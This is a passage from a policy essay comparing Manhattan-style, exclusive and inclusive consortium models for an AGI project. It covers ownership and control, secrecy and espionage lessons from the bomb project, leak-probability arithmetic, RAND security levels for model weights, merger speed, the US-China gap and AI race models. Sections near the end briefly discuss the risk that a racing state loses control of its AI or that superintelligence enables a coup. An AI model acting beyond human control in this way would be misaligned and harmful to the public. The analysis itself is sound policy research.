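The comparison is weaker for control, although Bostrom applies it to influence as well as financial gains. Most small investors own shares through funds, and the fund managers usually cast the votes. Bostrom notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies, and compares this to citizens delegating power to elected politicians. But voters can remove a politician over a single decision, while people tend to choose an index fund for its low fees. Investors who disliked how a manager had voted on the release of an AI model could sell the fund, but they would rarely learn of the vote.

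Some companies also give outside shareholders very little power. Bostrom himself points out that the controlling stakes in Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) are closely held. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in either company, but outside investors together cannot outvote the people who control it.

A foreign investor in Anthropic would have kept all its shares on 12 June 2026 but lost the use of the company's two best models, and no shareholder vote could have restored that access.

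Bostrom accepts that a host government could still restrict access in this way, but replies that other countries would have even less influence over an American national project. He adds that their governments could apply pressure by means other than shares, such as by regulating AI products in their own markets or, as a last resort, seizing data centres on their territory. This argument is persuasive for large markets such as the European Union, but a poor country with few customers and no data centres would have almost nothing to bargain with.

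Fast progress would shift control further from shareholders to officials. Bostrom expects that ordinary regulation could not keep up with very rapid improvements in AI, and that the government would need to work unusually closely with the company. Officials might meet its managers regularly, work inside the company or, at the extreme, run it as a public-private partnership. If they could also stop a training run and take a copy of the model, the project would be state-directed, even if people in a hundred countries still owned the shares.

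## How well can each model keep secrets, and at what cost?

An AI project could try to keep three things secret: its existence, its methods, and its model weights. A rival who learns that the project exists gains only a warning. One who learns its methods can build a similar model more cheaply, and one who steals the weights has the model.

The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project before it had a name. Soviet intelligence heard of British and American plans for a bomb in September 1941, probably from John Cairncross, a private secretary in the British government, according to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. Secrecy provided another clue. A young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly become scarce, and in April 1942 he wrote to warn Stalin.

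A national AI project would be even harder to hide. It might use more electricity than New York City, and well-known researchers would leave their jobs and stop publishing. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) warn that local records and freedom-of-information requests could also reveal sensitive details of a site. An inclusive consortium with published rules would not try to hide its existence. For AI, secrecy therefore mostly means protecting methods and weights.

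### How the bomb project kept secrets

Compartmentalisation means giving each worker only the information their task requires. Vannevar Bush's research office already did this with scientists, and the Army extended it to almost everything. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how officials split up factory blueprints so that nobody saw much of the whole. They told suppliers not to make and assemble equipment in the same place, and plant managers divided orders for raw materials among several firms. Workers at the electromagnetic plant received a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

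Written agreements controlled what one laboratory could tell another. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, agreed that Chicago and Los Alamos would exchange only information that helped the work at both. The agreement named the people who could take part and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and timetables. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to visit Chicago.

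On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship also asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Compliance was voluntary, but the project's staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. Some stories still got through. For example, several Tennessee newspapers printed an official's remark that a secret plant in the state was working on a weapon that might end the war. The censors had the story withdrawn before it spread widely.

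FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), citing the Manhattan Project's official history, reports that security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943, officers looked into why Protestant ministers in the South were preaching about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

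The vetting rules were strict, but Groves overrode them when he needed someone. Oppenheimer had given money to causes that the Communist Party supported, and his wife and brother were former members. In June 1943 a counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the party, and listed replacing him as one option. Groves ordered his clearance the next month, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

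### The spies at Los Alamos

Counterintelligence officers found people at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories who were passing information to Soviet agents. The laboratories dismissed them, and the Army drafted some into posts where it could watch them. In 1944 the project's internal historians wrote that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, found this mistaken claim in a newly declassified page.

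At Los Alamos, Groves's officers tapped telephones and read the mail but did not catch a single spy, as Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out. There were at least three:

- **Klaus Fuchs** was a German refugee physicist and a committed communist. He offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941, while he was working on Britain's atomic research. He came to Los Alamos with the British mission, joined the Theoretical Division and passed on detailed information about the design of the bomb. He confessed in January 1950.
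- **Theodore Hall**, an American physicist, was 19 when he contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. His information on implosion was less detailed than Fuchs's but helped to confirm it. The FBI learned about him in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing, and the government did not want to reveal in court that it had decoded Soviet messages.
- **David Greenglass**, an Army machinist, worked on implosion. His wife carried his information to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who gave it to Soviet intelligence.

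None of the three knew that the others were spying. According to the Department of Energy, most of the project's spies were volunteers who acted out of political conviction rather than for money.

These cases are evidence against relying on vetting. Security officers distrusted Oppenheimer, who is not among the known spies, but missed Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, who were spies. A ban on foreigners would have kept out Fuchs but not Hall or Greenglass, who were from New York.

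The evidence on compartmentalisation is mixed. The bomb design leaked from the one laboratory where Groves had let scientists talk freely, which suggests that his stricter rules helped elsewhere. But a theoretical physicist like Fuchs needed to understand the design to do his job, so he could have given away a lot even under strict rules.

### How much did the Soviet Union save?

The Department of Energy estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The first Soviet device, tested in August 1949, was almost identical to the one tested at Trinity. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says the Soviets avoided approaches that had failed for the Americans and needed only a fraction of the money, time and people.

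Wellerstein doubts that anyone can quantify how much time espionage saved the Soviets. Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated all of the work themselves. Most of the effort went into making uranium-235 and plutonium, and the Soviets largely had to work out how to do that on their own, though they had some stolen information on it too.

Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, likewise thinks the main obstacles to a Soviet bomb were a shortage of uranium, damaged heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians. An organisation that Groves helped to set up controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Spying could save the Soviet Union a year or more on design, but it couldn't supply mines and factories, so the country still needed four years after Trinity to build a bomb.

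### Why stolen weights are worse than a stolen design

Training is the expensive part of the work, and a thief who copies the resulting weights doesn't need to repeat it. The nearest equivalent in 1945 would have been stealing the plutonium, but staff at Hanford would have noticed it was missing. A developer still has its weights after they are copied, so it may not know about the theft.

Harris and Harris argue that a theft would immediately erase the developer's lead in pre-training. The developer might even fall behind, since the thief would also have its own discoveries and could spend the money it had saved on improving the model.

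A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model, which provides some protection. Models often do better with more computing time on a problem, so Harris and Harris think the original owner could stay ahead by using more chips. Limits on chip exports would therefore still matter after a theft. The stolen copy would also become outdated unless the thief could improve it or steal the next one.

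Training methods are more like the bomb design, because a rival who learns how to train a better model must still pay for the training. But researchers at leading AI companies told Harris and Harris that a single idea can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. In their hypothetical example, the idea would cut the cost of a model from $10 billion to $1 billion.

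RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) similarly finds that some methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but as RAND notes, knowledge of methods is spread across code, documents, messages and people. Stolen methods may remain useful for longer than stolen weights, since a rival can apply them to later models.

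### What is the chance that someone leaks?

A simple formula shows why the number of people who know a secret matters. If each of N people has a probability p of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak in t years is

1 − exp(−pNt)

The product pNt is the expected number of leaks, and exp(−pNt) is the chance that there are none.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar formula to test whether large conspiracies could stay hidden. Grimes estimated p from secrets that eventually came out. The US National Security Agency, for instance, had about 30,000 employees and kept its PRISM surveillance programme secret for about six years, until Edward Snowden revealed it. Grimes assumed the chance of exposure by then was at least one half, which gives a rate of about 4.09 in a million per person per year. This estimate is deliberately low, since it counts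 all 30,000 employees and most of them probably knew nothing about PRISM. A scandal over the FBI's forensic laboratory, which involved about 500 people, gave a rate 60 times higher.

The Manhattan Project's contractors employed about 125,000 people at the peak. If all of them had known the secret for three years, Grimes's low rate of 0.00000409 leaks per person per year would give about 1.5 expected leaks and a 78% chance of at least one. With 5,000 people, the chance would be 6%.

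| People who know the secret for three years | Chance of a leak at the low rate | Chance at the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 97% |
| 125,000 | 78% | Almost 100% |

Grimes's own version gives about 70% for 125,000 people. He used the chance of at least one leak in a year as the yearly rate, so several leaks in the same year count as one. His formula also assumes a constant number of people, as he noted in a *Correction* (2016), but the number in the Manhattan Project changed greatly.

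The formula is a good argument for compartmentalisation, because people who don't know a secret can't reveal it. If only 5,000 of the 125,000 workers understood what they were building, the risk falls from 78% to 6%.

However, the formula is a poor guide to espionage. If, say, 5,000 people worked at Los Alamos for two years, the three known spies would be a rate of 300 per million people per year, more than 70 times Grimes's low rate. The true rate was probably higher, since the laboratory had fewer people for most of that time and may also have had unidentified spies.

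One reason for the difference is that Grimes excludes outside agents. He assumes that leaks are rare and independent, and that everyone is equally likely to be the source. A foreign intelligence service looks for the people with the best access and may use their beliefs, money problems or families to recruit them. If it has already recruited one of the 500 most important people, cutting the staff from 5,000 to 500 does not reduce the risk. And a thief who breaks into a computer network may not need help from the staff.

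Grimes also assumes that any leak destroys the secret. The bomb project had more than 1,500 leaks, about a thousand times what the formula predicts, yet neither Germany nor Japan learned anything important. A spy, by contrast, gives the secret away while its owners still believe it is safe.

### RAND's security levels

For model weights, a more useful question is which attackers a company could stop. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels in a 2024 report for RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government. The report identifies 38 kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

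| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

By this standard, the Manhattan Project could stop German and Japanese intelligence but not a state that gave the bomb a very high priority. An AGI project would probably attract similar attention, so it would need SL5.

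Nobody has much experience of running a frontier AI company at that level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* tries to turn the idea into data-centre requirements that still let researchers work productively, but it only reached its first revision in 2026. RAND has since proposed five matching levels for methods, with 44 kinds of attack to consider.

Nevo, RAND's lead author, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not produce enough security, although companies have strong reasons to protect their property. One possible explanation comes from a former OpenAI researcher, who told Harris and Harris he guessed that the company's leaders expected little punishment for poor security but feared losing the race if they slowed down to improve it.

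### How secure are the companies?

AI companies do not publicly state which security level they have reached, as the speaker notes in FAR.AI's *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. After a year of work and more than 100 interviews, Harris and Harris concluded in April 2025 that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They advised the government to assume that China already knew all the companies' training methods.

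They think this could leave the Chinese government better informed about American AI than the US government, since US agencies cannot legally spy on American companies. They also think the United States has no real lead until it secures its laboratories, and that a government project that sped up research before doing so would help China as much as the United States.

Their evidence is hard to check because most of the interviewees are anonymous and parts of the report are redacted. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the company left two serious weaknesses unfixed for months, and that together these could have let an employee take its most valuable model weights. An opportunity for theft is weaker evidence than an actual theft. They also report that security had improved somewhat over the previous year.

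In an earlier investigation, insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, but the public cases Harris and Harris list concern other material. A former Google engineer stole AI-related trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms. A Chinese hacking group targeted OpenAI employees with deceptive messages, and Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a key from Microsoft that opened encrypted data on cloud servers.

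The Google case fits RAND's distinction between weights and methods, since an employee can take ideas out of a company even if its weights are safe. Seeing no sign of theft should reassure a company only modestly, since Groves's officers saw no sign of Fuchs's spying.

### Which model has the most to guard?

The three models differ in how many people know the methods, how many sites hold usable weights and how many governments do the vetting.

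| | Manhattan Project model | Exclusive consortium | Inclusive consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who know the methods | Perhaps a few hundred researchers | Staff from several companies | Staff from several companies and many countries |
| Sites with usable weights | One or a few | Perhaps one for each member | Few if members hold only encrypted pieces; many if each gets a copy |
| Nationalities | Mostly one | One, or a few allies | Many |
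| Who vets the staff | One government | One government or a few | Many governments, unless they agree on a joint system |

The number of sites can matter more than the number of members. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 10% chance of losing the weights in a year and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one loss is then 27% with three sites and 61% with nine. An inclusive consortium that kept its weights at one site could be safer than an exclusive one that gave copies to three companies. MacAskill's plan to split the encrypted weights among the founders also avoids keeping full copies at several sites, at least while nobody is running the model.

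A single site is also a more valuable target, so a rival would concentrate its efforts there. This is partly why Hadshar and Davidson were unsure whether merging the Western projects would make theft less likely. Still, a central project would have fewer places to protect than today's separate companies do.

Harris and Harris would build new data centres far from cities, where spies are easier to notice. They also argue that guarding the weights is not enough, because if an enemy disabled the secure data centre, the project would have to stop or move to a less secure one. They report that a $20,000 attack could disable a multibillion-dollar data centre for six months, and that preventing it would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. A government could pay for such measures under any of the three models, but a new site would take years to build, and existing companies would have to rely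 on improvements to old ones.

Each country that joins a secret project gives spies another way to enter it, as British and Canadian participation in the bomb project shows. Fuchs came through the British mission. Two other physicists who spied for the Soviet Union, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, joined British atomic research and then worked on the reactor project in Canada. The Soviet Union probably also first learned of the bomb from London. An AI consortium's security would similarly depend on the member with the weakest vetting, unless the members agreed on a joint vetting system that could reject their own citizens.

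MacAskill argues that a share of the benefits could give some countries less reason to steal secrets. The Soviet Union was an American ally when its spies entered Los Alamos, but it had no share in the project.

### What does secrecy cost?

#### Slower research

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that the project could have had uranium-235 eighteen months earlier. He blamed compartmentalisation for separating the people who held different parts of the answer. Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month and said the security policy was like working with three hands tied behind his back. Groves, however, believed compartmentalisation made people more efficient by keeping them on their own tasks (National Counterintelligence Center).

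Szilard probably overstated the delay. Leaking tanks, faulty magnets and the missing diffusion barrier held up the uranium plants, and better communication would not obviously have fixed any of these. But if he was even roughly right, secrecy delayed the Americans by about as much time as spying saved the Soviet Union.

AI researchers might lose even more, since they depend on quick experiments and shared code. Harris and Harris want much stricter security, including questions about relatives and travel, constant monitoring, and inspections of personal phones and laptops. They concede that these measures would slow research and frustrate researchers. They suggest that the government help pay for tools that make secure work less tedious, and they expect many researchers to accept the inconvenience because they see their work as a calling.

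#### Fewer foreign staff

A senior researcher at a leading American laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high proportion were Chinese nationals. A project that admitted only people born in the United States would therefore lose more than half of such a team, and some of those excluded might go to work for a rival. Even a rule that admitted naturalised citizens would exclude many of the researchers the project needed.

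Harris and Harris say that Chinese intelligence pressures people, including some American citizens, who have relatives or property in China. They accept that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American AI, and that vetting involves a direct trade-off between security and talent. They propose faster and more thorough background checks, and more use of a programme that gives foreign scientists limited access to US national laboratories. That seems better than a ban, though it would still treat many loyal researchers as suspects because of where their families live.

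#### Less outside scrutiny

Groves applied compartmentalisation to members of Congress too. In February 1945 Congressman Albert Engel, who had heard rumours of waste, refused to approve the next year's funding without more information. The secretary of war and a colleague of Engel's persuaded him not to object in public. In May, two months before the project's first test, he and four other members toured the Tennessee works.

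A secret AI project could hide safety problems in the same way. Outside researchers could not test its models, and staff who saw only part of the work might not recognise a warning sign. Private companies already have some of this problem. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Harris and Harris want officials to have direct contact with researchers, especially those working on controlling AI. This would help the government but not independent scientists or the public.

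A consortium could be more selective about what it keeps secret. It could keep weights and training methods closed while publishing safety test results and letting approved outsiders repeat the tests. Some results would reveal dangerous abilities, so it would still have to withhold those.

Secrecy can also mislead the government that imposes it. Gordin found that the Americans who knew most about the bomb project tended to expect the longest wait for a Soviet bomb. Groves, who knew about the uranium monopoly, gave estimates of up to 20 years, while physicists with less access often said about five. The Soviet Union took four years. Groves had underestimated how ruthlessly Stalin would direct the economy, and agencies that kept information from each other could not easily correct his mistake. Gordin sees a similar problem in forecasts of AGI, where companies now hold much of the private information.

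#### Weaker public trust

The Manhattan Project gives some support to Chessen and Martell's fear that a secret military project would damage public trust. Even during the war, the Army's seizure of land near Hanford and the arrival of thousands of DuPont's workers caused resentment, rumours and hostile newspaper stories, which drew attention to the site. Army officers had to speak at local clubs to win people over.

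The Manhattan Project's own history attributes its security largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front (FAS). An AI project in peacetime could not count on either. People who thought it served a president, a company or a foreign government would have less reason to keep quiet, and employees who distrusted their managers might feel a duty to speak out.

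## Which model is fastest, and would its speed bring a lasting lead?

A government that merges AI laboratories loses time while it sets up the new project. It recovers that time only if the project runs faster than the separate laboratories would have.

### How long did earlier projects take to deliver?

| Project | Decision | First result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Warp Speed | US government announces it, May 2020 | First authorised vaccine, December 2020 | 7 months |
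| Intelsat | Founders sign interim agreements, August 1964 | First satellite launched, April 1965 | 8 months |
| SEMATECH | Chipmakers form it, 1987 | Research plant opens in Austin, late 1988 | A little over a year |
| Manhattan Project | Roosevelt approves full-scale production, December 1942 | Trinity test, July 1945 | 31 months |
| CERN | European governments set up a provisional council, February 1952 | First accelerator starts, August 1957 | 5½ years |
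| ITER | Members sign the agreement, November 2006 | Research operation, planned for 2034 | About 28 years |

The two quickest projects, Warp Speed and Intelsat, had a head start. Moderna began testing its COVID-19 vaccine on people in March 2020, two months before the government announced Warp Speed. Comsat, the American company that managed Intelsat's satellites, had ordered the first one before the other countries signed the Intelsat agreement. Intelsat took 31 months, as long as the Manhattan Project, if we count from the American law of August 1962 that provided for Comsat.

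An AI project would have a head start too, because the laboratories already have frontier models. Its set-up time would therefore depend mostly on how much the government changed. If officials contracted with existing companies and left staff and data centres where they were, work could continue almost without a break. Moving everyone to a secure site would take far longer, perhaps the couple of years that Aschenbrenner allows.

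A buyer in a hurry can get new hardware quickly. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus data centre in just over four months, when even 16 months would normally be very impressive. Governments rarely buy that quickly. Belfield expects that other customers would already have ordered the current generation of AI chips while allies were still planning a pilot project, so the partnership would have to commit to buying the next generation. He also admits that the F-35 programme, his preferred precedent, is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

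A national project that relied on contractors would probably start soonest. A closed club would start later because its members would first have to agree on terms, and an open consortium would usually start last. But the number of members only partly explains how fast a project moves. ITER has only seven members, and much of its delay came from the difficulty of the machine and the members' decision to build the parts separately. Intelsat's founders saved time by signing brief interim agreements and negotiating the permanent rules after they had launched a satellite.

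### When does a merger catch up?

Suppose the separate laboratories make one month of progress every month. A merger stops frontier work for *d* months and then multiplies the pace by *s*. After *t* months, the separate laboratories would have made *t* months of progress, and the merged project has made *s*(*t* − *d*). The two are equal when

t = d × s/(s − 1)

A merger that delays work by 12 months and then runs 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5) catches up after 36 months, while one that delays work by six months and then runs twice as fast catches up after 12.

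| Months lost in set-up | Pace rises by a quarter | Pace rises by half | Pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 60 months | 36 months | 24 months |
| 24 | 120 months | 72 months | 48 months |

The 36-month catch-up time assumes the worst case, in which work stops completely during the merger. If work continues at a fraction *f* of its old pace, the catch-up time falls to *d*(*s* − *f*)/(*s* − 1). With *f* at one half, it is 24 months. Keeping the laboratories running during the reorganisation therefore shortens the catch-up time considerably, which favours contracts and loose consortia over moving researchers to a remote site like Los Alamos.

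The rule's most doubtful assumption is that the merger also raises the pace permanently. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American chips would bring scaling forward by about a year, but this gain would happen only once. Afterwards, the project's compute would grow no faster than the country could install chips. If compute were the only gain, a merger that stopped all work for a year would produce no net gain in time.

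### What would raise or lower the pace?

Pooling compute would give a large but probably not enormous jump. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, Anthropic at least a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together used perhaps 15% of the world's AI compute, or about 2.4 million. Combined, the five would have had between three and four times as much as OpenAI alone. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, so merging them would have been equal to ten or eleven months of OpenAI's growth, close to Berg and Ho's figure.

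These five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran other companies' models, cloud services and the systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see. A government that wanted a bigger increase in compute would have to take chips from these users, many of them abroad.

Companies are also pooling compute without a government. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its competitor xAI. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, the two largest developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples, which gives them about 80% within five years. A merger between two equal companies would then only double what each had, and there would be little compute elsewhere to add, so a government that waits would gain less from pooling.

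Shared findings would also help, but mostly near the start. The lasting gain is the saving from not running the same experiment three times, which was probably SEMATECH's main benefit.

However, Forethought expects a central project to be more bureaucratic and less innovative. With fewer laboratories, fewer people can pursue an idea that the leadership thinks is wrong. Strict security would also slow research, and Belfield expects it to severely hurt recruitment and retention.

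Small losses of this kind add a lot to the break-even time. Suppose a merger would raise the pace by half if everything went well, but bureaucracy and resignations reduce its output by a fifth. The pace then rises by only a fifth (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2), and a 12-month standstill takes 72 months to make up instead of 36.

A Manhattan-style project would pool the most resources but probably also suffer the most from secrecy and resignations. If members of an exclusive consortium kept their own laboratories, researchers could still pursue rival ideas, but the consortium would pool fewer resources. An inclusive consortium would also need time for its members to vote. There is no good evidence on which of the three would be fastest once established.

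AI that does AI research might change the calculation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) imagines 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade's work would take a year. More chips would then mean more AI researchers, so pooled compute could raise the pace for much longer. But separate laboratories would also automate their research, and *s* measures only the speed that the merger adds.

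### How big is the American lead?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depend heavily on the test. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure fits the earlier decline.

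Then, in late October, the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index to include real software engineering, scientific tasks, harder reasoning problems and more unpublished questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) gives the new scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks twelfth with 47, 28% below Claude Fable 5.2.

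The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version of the index, which means much of the apparent change comes from the new questions. But 祁, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the revision is reasonable because long and difficult tasks are now a better measure of a model than factual questions. If that is right, the summer's figures understated the gap.

A lead here means the time a rival would need to catch up, which none of these percentages measures. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the lag at up to nine months. That is short compared with the set-up times above but long compared with the time between model releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, and Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn. A project that made no progress for a year could miss two or more generations of models.

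Extending the break-even rule shows what would happen to a nine-month lead. The figures below are in months of progress at today's pace, and a minus sign means China is ahead.

| What happens | Lead after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger, both countries keep their pace | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| US loses 6 months, then doubles its pace | 9 | 21 | 33 |
| US loses 12 months, then runs half as fast again | −3 | 3 | 9 |
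| The same, but China speeds up by a quarter at once | −6 | −3 | 0 |

A quick and successful merger would bring a commanding lead if China did nothing. A slower one could temporarily give China the lead, just when the American project was most disorganised. Forethought thinks that if China responded by merging its own laboratories, it might do so faster and more efficiently than the United States.

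### What is China's government already directing?

China has its own state-directed crash programme, but it is for making chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that scientists at a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, which print the most advanced chips, and former ASML engineers had helped copy the technology. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes, and some recruits worked under false names. One person familiar with the effort called it China's version of the Manhattan Project.

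According to Reuters, the prototype could produce the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

This programme fits the Manhattan Project model much better than AGI does. ASML has already shown that the machine is possible, everyone will know when a copy works, and no Chinese company could easily have paid for it alone. If the programme succeeds, it will weaken the export controls that any lasting American lead partly depends on. For now, China's frontier models come mostly from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which compete with each other much as American companies do.

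The two governments also dispute how those companies caught up. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial" scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation costs far less than discovering everything independently. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as standard practice in talks that July. An American official quoted in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* called it the main reason for China's progress, but people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several factors.

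Qi credits China's progress largely to efficient algorithms and training. He also thinks American companies are now trying to stop their models' abilities from spreading, which would force Chinese developers to rely more on their own data, chips and ideas.

If distillation matters as much as the US government believes, a lead depends on who can use the best model as well as on how fast its developers work. Nobody can distil a secret model that is never sold, so a national project could keep its lead longer than a company with millions of customers, though it would give up the revenue from sales. An open consortium that offered cheap access to the whole world would be the most exposed of the three to distillation, unless it withheld its newest model.

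### Do fewer competitors make a race safer?

A larger lead is valuable partly because it gives the leader time to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses this with a model in which teams can go faster by neglecting safety.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins the race. If the winner's precautions are 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. When μ is high, capability matters more to winning than skimping on precautions. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if a team does not mind who succeeds, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

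Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its precautions slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning, and it values winning more the greater its enmity. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* when it would have won anyway. These effects balance when each team's precautions are μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

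Knowledge makes matters worse. With maximum enmity and μ equal to 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second team. Its level of precaution equals its lead in capability divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, so halving the enmity makes the leader as careful as doubling its lead would.

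More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. The weak teams then take the risks, and if skill matters enough, extra teams make a weak one less likely to win. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

The model gives some support to merging laboratories, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. But a merger can change the enmity between teams as well as their number. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk depends on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*), so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. If Washington turned five competing companies into one national project and Beijing did the same, there would be fewer racers, but they would fear each other more, and the world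 might be no safer.

The model is highly simplified. It assumes that every team dislikes every other equally, although OpenAI presumably fears Anthropic less than either government fears the other. It also assumes that teams choose their precautions once, while real developers can change course when they see a warning sign. The result on information should not count against inspections, because knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it has kept a promise. Armstrong and colleagues also accept that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

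### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. They start by granting its two assumptions: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this.

One consequence is a risk of war. If superintelligence could make China's nuclear weapons useless, an American project would threaten China's survival, and China might attack before the project was finished. China would have less reason to use force if it could steal the research and keep up, but then the project would bring no lead.

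Another danger is that a state would be more likely to lose control of its AI. Only very rapid progress could give one state a decisive advantage, because other countries could keep up with slower progress, but rapid progress leaves the least time to develop safeguards. The third danger is that winning the race might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect, because whoever controlled a weapon that could defeat every foreign army could also overthrow the American government.

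They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their numerical example, both countries get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If the other side holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* exceeds one ninth, so even poor verification would provide enough trust.

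But the answer depends on the numbers. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to exceed one half. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would help. Katzke and Futerman give a much less encouraging example, in which an American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. It regards both outcomes as equally terrible, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would not build superintelligence.

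The argument is therefore strongest against people who accept that the dangers are great but think a race is unavoidable. It will not persuade an official who believes that the United States would control the AI, keep its democracy and avoid a war. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

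Verification may be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI because the project would need the largest data centres. In 2026, however, the companies that train the most capable models also sell them, and may use the same kinds of chips to serve customers. A secret military project might be easier to identify than a commercial one gradually approaching the same goal.

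### Would China sabotage the project?

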